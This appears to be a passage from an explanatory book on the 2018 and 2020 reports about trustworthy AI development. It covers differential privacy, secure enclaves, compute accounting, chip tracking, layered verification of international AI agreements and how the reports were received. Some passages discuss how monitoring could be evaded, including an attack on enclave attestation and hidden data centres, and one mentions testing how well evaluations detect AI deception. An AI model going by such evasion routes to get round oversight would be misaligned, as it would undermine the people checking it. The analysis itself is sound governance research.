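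A simple version of encrypted computation needs only addition. Suppose three hospitals have 12, 7 and 20 patients with a rare disease and want to know the total without revealing their own numbers. The first hospital splits its 12 into three random-looking parts that add up to 12, say 50, −90 and 52. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. The other hospitals do the same with their numbers. Each hospital then adds up the three parts it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total, 39.

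Although no hospital has seen another's number, the first two can still work out the third's if they share their own. They subtract their combined 19 patients from the total of 39 and get 20. Training a large model this way also takes far more calculation and communication than addition does, and the 2020 report lists this overhead as the method's main drawback.

### Privacy from a coin flip

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* illustrates differential privacy with a survey. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, while those who get tails flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

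If 20% of them have cheated, about 500 people answer truthfully and 100 of these say "yes". Of the 500 who answer at random, about 250 say "yes". That makes 350 in all, or 35%. If *p* is the true share of cheats and *y* the share of "yes" answers, then *y* = *p*/2 + 1/4. The researcher sees only *y*, so she rearranges the formula to get *p* = 2*y* − 1/2. With *y* at 35%, this gives 70% − 50% = 20%, the true share.

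She learns the overall rate, but no single answer proves whether that person cheated. Cheats say "yes" 75% of the time and honest people 25%, so 150 of the 350 people who said "yes" are cheats. That is about 43%, compared with 20% of the whole group.

Differential privacy limits this leak by requiring that a change to one person's data multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.718 and a smaller ε means more privacy. In the survey the ratio is 75/25 = 3, so ε is about 1.1. The leaks add up if the researcher repeats the question. A person who said "yes" twice, with fresh coin flips each time, would have a 69% chance of being a cheat. Organisations therefore set a *privacy budget*, a limit on the total leak.

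Privacy also reduces accuracy. The survey would need about 5,700 people to estimate the rate as precisely as 1,000 honest answers to a direct question would. Needing more people is a small problem for a company with a hundred million users but a serious one for a study of a rare disease.

A value of ε is a much more precise claim than a promise to take privacy seriously, but it may not offer the protection users expect. If a study finds that smokers get more cancer, an insurer can draw conclusions about any smoker, including one who took part. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because the insurer would have learned the same thing without that person's data. A user would also need evidence that the company's software adds the noise the company claims.

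In 2020 only large technology companies with experts in both cryptography and machine learning tended to use privacy-preserving methods. The seventh recommendation called for shared tools and common standards to help more developers use them.

### Examining a private model

Encrypted computation could in principle help with audits. The 2020 report mentions a planned service from OpenMined, an open-source community, that would let a model's owner and a data owner make a prediction together without revealing the model or the data to each other. With a similar service, an auditor could test a company's model without revealing the test questions to the company or seeing the model's parameters. Secure enclaves are a hardware-based way to do the same thing.

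The outsiders who examined OpenAI's records in 2026 did so at its offices. In November OpenAI announced that it would also admit staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to assess its models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets terms including a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules on publication. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its part is a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

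*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* still treats privacy-preserving tools as a possible way to provide deeper access to models. A secure room lets investigators read documents and question employees, which no encryption method allows. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, argues that on-site work allows both deeper assessments and stronger security.

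Of the three software mechanisms, audit trails have the best claim so far to have produced evidence that outsiders rely on, because the revised account of the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's records. But a company can admit only a few people to its offices, and it chooses them. Encrypted access could eventually serve many more researchers, including some a company would never invite.

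## Secure chips, measuring computing power and computing for academics

Encrypted computation protects data through mathematics but requires much more calculation. *Secure enclaves*, which are isolated areas of a processor, use hardware to protect the data inside them, and can do so even if an intruder has taken over the operating system. The eighth recommendation of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* is to bring such protection to AI chips. The ninth and tenth also concern hardware: measuring computing power and giving academics more of it.

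### How a chip proves what it is running

An enclave is of little use to a distant customer who can't verify that the machine has one, which *remote attestation* makes possible. When the machine starts, its hardware computes a short code, called a measurement, from the software it loads. Changing one line of the software would change the measurement. The chip signs the measurement with a secret key, and the customer checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the measurement matches the approved software. The customer sends data only after both checks pass.

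A law firm could use attestation to check a translation company's server before sending it a contract. Someone who pays for a powerful AI model could check that the provider isn't running a cheaper one. The 2020 report gave special attention to a guarantee that a model will never leave a particular chip.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is any good, so someone still has to read its code. An appendix to the 2020 report describes Google's Project Oak, which publishes its code for this reason. Oak attaches a policy to each piece of data, and an enclave passes the data on only after confirming that the receiving enclave will obey the policy. The software can't check some conditions, such as a ban on commercial use.

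### What AI chips lacked in 2020 and what they offer now

In 2020, enclaves were common on ordinary processors but not on the specialised chips used for the largest AI models. A chipmaker has to recover the cost of developing an enclave from sales of the chip that contains it. AI chip designs could become outdated quickly, some sold in small numbers, and many of the companies developing them were much smaller than Intel or Nvidia. Some designs might also have needed an entirely new kind of protection.

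The 2020 report cites a test in which researchers trained ResNet-32, a small image recognition model, in an enclave on an ordinary processor. Each pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes, 5% longer than the 12.3 minutes it took without protection. The final accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 92.4% without protection, which means about 21% more errors. An enclave alone shouldn't change what a program calculates, so the extra errors probably came from something else in the private set-up. Both versions ran on an ordinary processor, so the comparison leaves out what may have been the largest drawback, which is that a developer who wanted an enclave for a large model would have had to give up much faster AI chips.

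Nvidia has since built such protection into its AI chips. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 encrypts data passing between it and the main processor, but not its own memory or the direct links between H100s. Its successor, the B100, encrypts both.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how confidential computing affects the performance of B200 chips, which are from the same generation as the B100. They ran the same work on the same machine with the protection on and off.

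| Work | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one chip | Under 1% |
| Running a model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Running a model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Training a model on eight chips | 10–13% |
| Running a model with badly configured software | 30–40% |

The slowdown comes from communication, not calculation. Each instruction sent to the chip takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. In one artificial test, sending 181 instructions separately at each step made the work take 2.4 times as long, but bundling them cut the slowdown to 4%. Training slows down more because the chips have to keep exchanging results over encrypted links.

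Brundage and colleagues asked in 2018 whether secure processors could be made affordable. Results from Asad and Grunseid suggest that they are now affordable for running models. Both work for Confidential.ai, but they note that Nvidia has reported a similar result.

They measured only the speed of the protection and assumed that it worked, but it does not always work. Researchers at Purdue and Georgia Tech found an attack that defeated the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple, though SecurityWeek reports that the attacker needs physical access to the machine. The attack can also undermine Nvidia's attestation, which would let someone run AI work unprotected while a distant customer believed the protection was on.

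A hospital that rents computers from a reputable cloud company may accept this risk, since strangers seldom get near the servers. But a company that makes claims about its own data centre has full physical access to the servers. Attestation is therefore weakest when whoever is checking the claim distrusts the machine's owner, as a regulator or rival might. It is more convincing if the developer rents its machines from a cloud company that would refuse to help it cheat.

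### Counting operations

Even perfect attestation of one machine would not reveal what a company does on its other machines. The ninth recommendation, to account in detail for the computing power used in one project, addresses this problem.

In 2020 many developers published such totals, but they had no standard way to calculate them. An operation on 8-bit numbers needs less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers, yet they count equally in a simple total, and many projects mix the two. Reused models cause a larger problem. If a company uses 10²⁴ operations to adapt a model that someone else trained with 10²⁵, it could honestly report either 10²⁴ or 1.1 × 10²⁵, 11 times as much.

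With a common standard, an auditor could compare a company's reported total with what its machines were able to do. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. It runs them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and achieves 40% of their maximum speed:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

If the company reports a single project that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about a third of the total is unexplained. That third may have gone to a secret project, or to failed runs and small experiments. The 40% figure is also an estimate. At 26%, the chips would have done only 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the reported project would account for all of them. The auditor would therefore need the machines' logs or electricity records before accusing anyone.

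The auditor can also estimate the total from the model itself. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each *token*, a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company's model fits that description, its report about the project is probably accurate, and the auditor can concentrate on what the chips did the rest of the time.

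EU law relies on this kind of arithmetic. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI, the European Commission (2025) gives two methods, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's design. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains that the EU presumes a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, and its estimate should be accurate to within 30%. This margin matters most near the threshold, where a developer that had used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations could estimate 0.9 × 10²⁵ and conclude that the extra duties did not apply.

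As a rough test under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification used more than a third as much computing power as the original training. The company that added 10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 10²⁵ would fall well below that threshold. This rule is easy to apply but could miss important changes, since a little extra training can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

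These duties go further than the 2020 report, which did not favour requiring comprehensive accounting from everyone because it was unclear whether a standard was workable. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million for violations (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

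Outsiders can estimate some of the figures without a company's help. Epoch AI catalogues large data centres using building permits, company documents and satellite images. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Epoch AI had identified facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. An auditor could use such data to check how many chips a company owns, but satellite images don't show which projects use the chips.

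### Computers for people who check claims

Most academics have far less computing power than the companies whose claims they might want to test. With 100 chips, repeating the 90-day training run described above would take almost 25 years. The 2020 report's tenth recommendation is to narrow this gap with more public funding for academic computing.

The report says academics could use the extra computing power to build open alternatives to commercial systems, run large models on their own machines to look for flaws, test AI systems with other AI, and repeat training runs to check a company's figures. It acknowledges that people checking a model may not always need as much computing power as its developers, because running a model takes less than training it. But they may have to run it a great many times, and some models are too large for a single computer.

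Companies were already donating computing time to academics in 2020, but that year's report preferred public money because a company's donations depend on how well its business is doing, and because researchers with no financial stake are better placed to judge the company's claims.

The main American public programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers, data and models. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot began in January 2024 and was due to expire in January 2026, but is becoming permanent. The National Science Foundation (NSF) says the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects and has over 25 private partners. Bruch (2026) reports that the NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations centre for the programme.

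The $35 million understates what researchers receive, because it is for running the programme, and other public bodies and companies also supply computing. As a rough comparison, if AI chips cost $30,000 each, $35 million would buy fewer than 1,200 of them, while there are 20.2 million in the world.

NAIRR only partly meets the 2020 recommendation. Its purpose is scientific discovery in general, so the 800 projects do not show how much academics have done to check companies' claims. Its private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. A researcher who relies on computing donated by a company may hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding about it, and the company could reduce its donation later. The 2020 report proposed public funding as a way to avoid this dependence.

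### From tracking uranium to tracking chips

In an appendix to the 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues considered whether governments could monitor the ingredients of AI as inspectors monitor uranium and chemical plants. They thought computing hardware was the obvious candidate, but they knew of no major public effort to survey it at the time and weren't sure which machines to count. Video game consoles, for instance, held a large share of the world's computing power but played little part in AI. They also worried that a public ranking might encourage countries to race for the most computing power.

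The 2020 report returned to the idea in an appendix on arms control. A country that breaks an arms control treaty faces no world police force, only the reactions of other countries, so each side wants to know whether the other is cheating. The appendix lists four conditions that make such agreements more likely to succeed:

- a clear line separates banned weapons from permitted ones
- the weapon's horror outweighs its military value
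- countries can tell whether others are complying
- only a few countries need to take part

AI does badly on the first condition because the same system can serve many purposes. The authors therefore thought a broad ban on military AI was unlikely to succeed, though narrower bans might. They saw more promise in using hardware to check compliance. Code and trained models are very easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that people can count and inspect, and each can do only a known number of operations a second. The authors stressed that this idea was exploratory and would be hard to put into practice.

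Five years later, Brundage helped develop the idea in much more detail in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines how countries could check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. One such rule might require developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them widely. Inspectors would have to confirm that each country had described its known projects truthfully and had no secret ones. The researchers propose six "layers" of verification.

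| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; a country may distrust the chips' supplier |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Inspectors repeat parts of the declared work and use measurements such as power consumption to check that it accounts for the total | Inspectors probably need separate computers that both sides trust |
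| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Loyal accomplices may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Countries spy on each other | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The sensors would let inspectors do the auditor's calculation for a whole country. Using several layers of verification makes cheating harder, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, three layers would miss one violation in eight, and six would miss one in 64. But a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

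Baker and colleagues conclude that countries could eventually verify such rules with confidence, but they expect that cheats could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly lists methods that will be ready in time only if research begins early. Countries may also have to modify or retire some chips already in use, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

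### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that most of the detail concerned monitoring known facilities. They consider that part manageable, because inspectors who can't establish what a facility is doing could insist on shutting it down. They also think countries could track new chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the specialised memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that the most advanced chip factories need.

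They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a data centre of that size would match the one in the auditor's example. It would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. A data centre half that size, which satellites might miss, would take about 58 days. Hidden facilities will become harder to find if developers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer operations, since smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

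Sales records and other documents can help, but only partly. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical feasibility and left out gaming chips, so the practical difficulties are probably greater than they describe.

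The United States is considering a more limited kind of tracking to enforce its export controls. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of advanced chips to stop them from being smuggled to China. One option is for the chip to answer signals from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 300 kilometres of the server.

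CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, concludes that such checks are feasible at a "non-trivial cost" and would give investigators useful leads, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention. The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond when journalists asked about it. Knowing where a chip is would help to find hidden facilities but would not show what the chip is doing.

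### Privacy, power and political will

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that today's AI chips have much of what hardware monitoring requires, but that nobody has proved such monitoring works at scale. It warns that careless monitoring could harm users, and that countries may resist inspections that could expose their trade secrets. A sensor that measures electricity reveals relatively little, whereas a tap on the data passing between chips might expose a company's model. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to very large projects and let inspectors check a claim without seeing the secrets behind it, though much of the technology for this doesn't exist yet.

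Hardware controls could also concentrate power. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include "kill switches" for turning chips off. These switches would make an agreement easier to enforce, but whoever controlled them could threaten another country's hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories. A government might also suspect that a rival had hidden such a switch in the chips it exported.

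Better verification would not by itself make countries want an agreement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, have called for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU supports them, while the United States opposes international regulation. Even if countries agreed on a limit, such as a maximum number of operations, they would still need to know that staying below it made AI safe. Baker and colleagues leave that question to other research.

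They suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of kill switches, to guard against abuse. This would stop one government from turning off another's computers on its own, but it could also let an ally of a country that broke the rules block a justified shutdown.

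## How governments, companies and critics took up the reports

Many of the practices in the two reports are now in use or under discussion, but they might have spread anyway. Evidence of the reports' influence has to come from their readers, the documents that cite them and their authors' later work.

### Press coverage in 2018

The 2018 report made international news, and much of the coverage followed how its authors' institutions promoted it. The University of Cambridge announced that experts were "sounding the alarm" and called the report "a clarion call" about a "clear and present danger". The report is calmer and describes itself as exploratory. In the same announcement, Brundage spoke of "superhuman hacking, surveillance, persuasion, and physical target identification". He added that systems worse than people at a task could also matter, because they are much easier to scale up than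 human labour.

Journalists mostly kept the 2018 report's alarming tone. BusinessWorld's *Security experts raise the alarm over 'malicious use' of AI tech* opens with dictators, criminals and terrorists. In *4 Things Everyone Should Fear About Artificial Intelligence and the Future*, Vanian (2018) told Fortune's readers that the authors were worried about practical problems such as automated hacking and weren't predicting a robot takeover. More people probably saw the headline than read that reassurance. Vice wrote that researchers had met to discuss malicious uses of "superhuman artificial intelligence", although the report covers only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. But Vice also quoted the authors' admission that they disagreed about many things.

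Two months later, Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) repeated much of the Cambridge announcement, including the quotations, but dropped the words "clear and present" before "danger". Coverage like this shows that the authors' institutions could get attention, but it's poor evidence that anyone outside them had examined the forecasts.

The long list of institutions may also have discouraged criticism. *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?*, a blog post of 21 February 2018, begins with the joke that "only a fool would dare criticise" a report from such distinguished bodies.

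### The charge of "techno panic"

Kenan Malik, a columnist for the Observer, criticised the 2018 report in The Guardian's *Worry less about the march of the robots, more about techno panic* (2018), though he preferred it to the apocalyptic warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk because it dealt with technology that was available or nearly so. He concluded from its examples that AI would bring more acute forms of familiar problems. His conclusion has held up well for hacking. In 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that attackers with AI tools worked faster and at lower cost but exploited only known weaknesses.

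Malik objected mainly that the report paid too much attention to technology and too little to the society in which it is used. He wrote that people had been faking photographs with Photoshop for 30 years, and that the public had become more sceptical and better at spotting fakes. He thought false news spread because society had fragmented and people believed whatever suited their view of the world. However, as Brundage and colleagues had warned, a guilty politician can more easily dismiss a genuine recording when the public expects fakes.

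He made a similar argument about the report's story of a cleaning robot that kills a finance minister with a bomb. If guards fail to check for explosives, a person could carry out the same attack, so the problem is security. This is only half right, because although a check would stop both the robot and the person, without one the person would probably die or be caught. In the story, the assassin is somewhere else and the police have no further leads. Brundage and colleagues gave this anonymity as one reason to expect AI to change attacks.

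Malik was also wary of the proposed remedies. He feared that people would accept more state surveillance to keep AI safe, or agree to restrict some research findings to a few individuals and institutions. Brundage and colleagues had not recommended such restrictions, but within a year OpenAI withheld GPT-2. The possibility of restrictions therefore deserved the public debate Malik asked for.

He came closest to saying that the report neglected present harms when he remarked that drones were killing people in 2018 mainly in the name of the "war on terror". The report defines malicious use from the victim's side, and that definition could in principle cover a government's drone strikes. But the past drone attacks it describes were by the Islamic State and Hamas.

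The authors had partly answered both charges when the report came out. On alarmism, co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said in the Cambridge announcement that hype about AI had outstripped the facts for decades but no longer did. On present harms, BusinessWorld quotes him telling reporters that the report was about "deliberate harm". This explains why the authors left out biased algorithms and lost jobs, but it doesn't show that deliberate attacks deserved more attention than those harms, which the authors had not claimed.

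### A citation in Congress

The clearest official citation comes from the United States. Will Hurd and Robin Kelly, the chairman and ranking member of a House subcommittee on information technology, began holding hearings on AI in February 2018. They published their conclusions on 25 September, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Hurd and Ranking Member Kelly Release New Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

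Hurd and Kelly (2018), in *Rise of the Machines*, discussed four challenges: jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use. They cited Brundage and colleagues twice on malicious use. They quoted the prediction that attacks would become more effective, better targeted and harder to trace, and adopted the report's division into digital, physical and political security. They introduced the report as the work of OpenAI, which had testified at one of their hearings, so they may have learned of it through personal contact.

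Hurd and Kelly were less cautious than their source, Brundage and colleagues, who knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. Hurd and Kelly wrote that such attacks on the United States had begun, citing a Wall Street Journal item from November 2017. They also wrote, without giving any figures, that AI could make cyberattacks "exponentially" more severe.

Hurd and Kelly cited the 2018 report but drew little policy from it in their own paper. They wrote only that the government must consider the possible harms of malicious use and prepare to mitigate them, whereas on bias they recommended that agencies make sure their algorithms are open to inspection. They also recommended that an agreed way to measure the safety and security of AI products come before any new regulation, but they didn't attribute this idea to the 2018 report.

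### The House of Lords and other official bodies

Belfield, who co-wrote both reports, says that the 2018 report "was featured" in *AI in the UK*, published that year by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee's discussion of criminal misuse mentions two of the authors' institutions but doesn't cite the 2018 report in its footnotes. The committee credits written evidence from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for its explanation of how AI could automate targeted phishing. It also describes a visit to Cambridge, where it met researchers from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which had helped to organise the Oxford workshop.

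The Cambridge researchers told the committee that AI researchers could be naive about how others might apply their work. They suggested that around 1% of research should stay unpublished because the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits. Brundage and colleagues had given no such figure. When the committee put this to Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, he agreed that researchers had a duty to consider misuse but preferred guidelines to definite rules. He pointed out that 3D printing can produce both illegal guns and major medical advances.

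The committee instead recommended that universities and research councils require applicants for AI funding to show that they understand how others might misuse their research, and to describe how they will prevent it. This is more demanding than the 2018 report's recommendation that researchers take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, because an applicant who ignores the question loses the grant. The requirement also comes early enough to change a project, whereas a decision about publication comes after the researchers have done the work.

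The 2018 report, the Lords committee in London and the committee in Washington all used the same poll of people at a security conference. According to Brundage and colleagues and to Hurd and Kelly, 62% expected attackers to use AI within a year. The Lords committee wrote that 62% believed hackers were already using machine learning. It cited the company that ran the poll, so the shared figure doesn't suggest that the peers took it from the report.

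A later British document resembles the 2020 report more closely. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which advised the British government, wanted an industry of independent services to check AI systems. Its *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) describes a process for "making and assessing verifiable claims to which organisations can be held accountable", which could almost be a summary of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Both documents borrow from accounting. The CDEI takes its model from the assurance engagement, which involves a responsible party, a practitioner who checks that party, and a user who relies on the result.

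### Citations and the article in *Science*

A research database run by the software company UPDF gives an undated count of 778 citations for Brundage and colleagues' 2018 report. This is a lot for a policy report, but it includes passing mentions and criticism as well as work that builds on the report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists the 2020 report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, in its bibliography alongside papers on audits and AI governance. Such a citation shows that the 2020 report had become part of the literature on its subject, but not that anyone changed a policy because of it.

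The direct sequel to the 2020 report, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), appeared in *Science* on 10 December 2021. This short article by twelve authors condensed the earlier report, which had 59. Two anonymous reviewers commented on the article, whereas nobody had formally peer reviewed the whole 2020 report.

The article by Avin and colleagues keeps seven of the ten mechanisms and leaves out the three that concern hardware, without giving a reason. In hindsight, these were the wrong three to drop for readers interested in international agreements, because later proposals for verifying such agreements rely heavily on chips and data centres.

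Avin and colleagues also regrouped the other seven mechanisms by who does the checking. The 2020 report had sorted them by whether they involved institutions, software or hardware. In the new grouping, red teaming, audit trails, interpretability and privacy-preserving machine learning help developers improve their own practices. Audits, bounties and incident sharing give outsiders a reason to evaluate developers and tell users what they find. This grouping makes it easier to see that customers learn nothing from a company's red team, however good it is, unless an auditor or someone else reports on its work.

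Avin and colleagues also put more weight on consequences. An audit builds trust only if companies suffer for failing it and auditors have strong incentives to report accurately. They wanted protection for auditors who raise concerns and clear policies at developers against retaliating against whistleblowers. They also stressed that bounties must not shift the burden of finding problems from developers to the public.

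The article goes further on antitrust law than the 2020 report's appendix by suggesting remedies for particular mechanisms. An independent third party could carry out red teaming, so competitors wouldn't have to work together directly. Companies could agree on common standards for audit trails if a government required them, or if the process was voluntary and open to everyone. Avin and colleagues cite work by Belfield and a co-author for the legal analysis.

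Avin and colleagues had some new examples from events since the 2020 report. Twitter had offered its bias bounty that summer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, had sorted AI incidents into failures of specification, robustness and assurance, with more than 100 examples of each. The EU had proposed a law that included incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors. Avin and colleagues presented the proposal as an example of regulation that such mechanisms make possible, but didn't claim that it came from the 2020 report.

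Avin and colleagues distinguish trust in a machine, which depends mainly on whether it works reliably, from trust in people, which also depends on what they want. They acknowledge that motives are crucial to some kinds of trust, but their article still mostly sets them aside. Two of the twelve authors, Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, were at OpenAI and received funding from it.

### Where the authors went

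Some of the authors later had the power to carry out the proposals themselves. According to its title page, the 2018 report lists its 26 authors in order of contribution, with Dario Amodei last. As head of Anthropic, he now has more control over how an AI company behaves than any of the other authors.

| Author | Part in the reports | Later position | Related work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | Led both | OpenAI, then AVERI, the auditing institute he co-founded | The release of GPT-2; standards for audits |
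| Jack Clark | Third author in 2018; co-author in 2020 | OpenAI, then Anthropic | The release of GPT-2; Anthropic's 2022 red teaming study |
| Dario Amodei | Last author in 2018 | Chief executive of Anthropic | The release of GPT-2 while at OpenAI; Anthropic's promise of deep access for outside evaluators |
| Helen Toner and Carrick Flynn | Co-authors of both | CSET | The think tank has studied AI incidents, red teaming and the tracking of chips |

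The link is strongest where the same person worked on both the proposal and the later practice, as Brundage did with auditing. It is weaker for Toner and Flynn, because a think tank may take up a subject without prompting from a particular employee.

Clark and Amodei already worked at OpenAI when they co-wrote the 2018 report, but this link does not show that the report influenced OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. The same beliefs about misuse may have led them both to write the report and to hold back the model, in which case OpenAI might have held it back even without the report.

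The Partnership on AI seems to have influenced the 2020 report, rather than the reverse. It was already working on incident sharing when the report came out, so the report gave wider publicity to an existing project.

Belfield writes that after the 2018 report came out, its authors consulted several governments, companies and civil society groups on its recommendations and ran workshops with the Alan Turing Institute on protecting the public's access to reliable information. He doesn't name the governments or companies, or say what any of them did as a result, though he had good reason to present the report as a success. But private conversations can influence officials who never cite the report, so the lack of a citation doesn't prove that a government ignored it.

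### Accountability researchers and the 2020 report

Bounties are the best-documented link between the 2020 report and accountability research. Rumman Chowdhury commented on drafts of the report and later led Twitter's bounty contest. Avin and colleagues also mention a project by the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, which was exploring bounties for many kinds of harm, including unfair bias. People who disagree about which dangers of AI matter most could evidently all use bounties.

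The participants described the problem differently. In CSER's *Towards trustworthy AI*, Belfield urged developers to go beyond "well-meaning ethical principles" and adopt concrete mechanisms. Heidy Khlaaf's employer, the safety consultancy Adelard, put more of the blame on existing regulations and norms. Its announcement of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* starts from the premise that they are insufficient to ensure responsible development.

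These positions are compatible, and the report supports both, but they lead to different judgements of success. A company that starts a bounty has done what Belfield asked, but someone who thinks the rules are inadequate will ask whether anything obliges the company to continue the bounty once it reveals an embarrassing problem.

### Influence or coincidence

Many of the reports' ideas were common before either was published, so a later policy that resembles one of them is weak evidence of the reports' influence. The American military was using red teams in the 1960s. When the Lords committee asked about the misuse of AI research, Chris Hankin of Imperial College London pointed to bug bounties as a precedent from computer security. The 2018 report's third recommendation was to bring practices like these into AI from other fields, so a company that adopted one could have taken it directly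 from those fields.

A law's resemblance to a report can be weak evidence that the report influenced it. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 20% chance that the 2020 report influenced the drafters of a law. If it did, there is a 90% chance that the law requires audits. If it didn't, the chance is still 80%, because audits are such a familiar idea. Learning that the law requires audits then raises the chance of influence only from 20% to about 22%.

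An unusual idea would be much better evidence of influence. If influenced drafters would include it half the time and others only 5% of the time, finding it in the law would raise the chance of influence from 20% to about 71%.

| Later event | Best evidence of a link | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US House subcommittee paper, 2018 | Two explicit citations | Strong for use of the report; weak for any effect on policy |
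| House of Lords committee report, 2018 | Evidence from institutes behind the report; Belfield's statement | Moderate for the authors' ideas; weak for the report |
| OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | Three people worked on both | Strong for shared people; uncertain for cause |
| Twitter's bias bounty, 2021 | Its leader had commented on drafts of the 2020 report | Moderate |
| EU's proposed AI Act, 2021 | Similar mechanisms | Weak |
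| CDEI's roadmap, 2021 | Similar wording | Weak |
| Launch of AVERI, 2026 | Brundage led both reports and co-founded the institute | Strong for continuity of purpose |

The CDEI's roadmap and the *Science* article both distinguish between trusting a company and the company deserving that trust. The CDEI published its roadmap two days before the article appeared, so the published article can't have been the source of the CDEI's distinction. The 2020 report, which had been public for more than a year and a half, could have been, but so could the older literature on trust that Avin and colleagues cite.

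A decision-maker's own records would be better evidence of a report's influence than a citation count. For instance, if OpenAI's staff discussed the 2018 report while deciding what to do with GPT-2, notes from early 2019 might show whether it changed anyone's mind.
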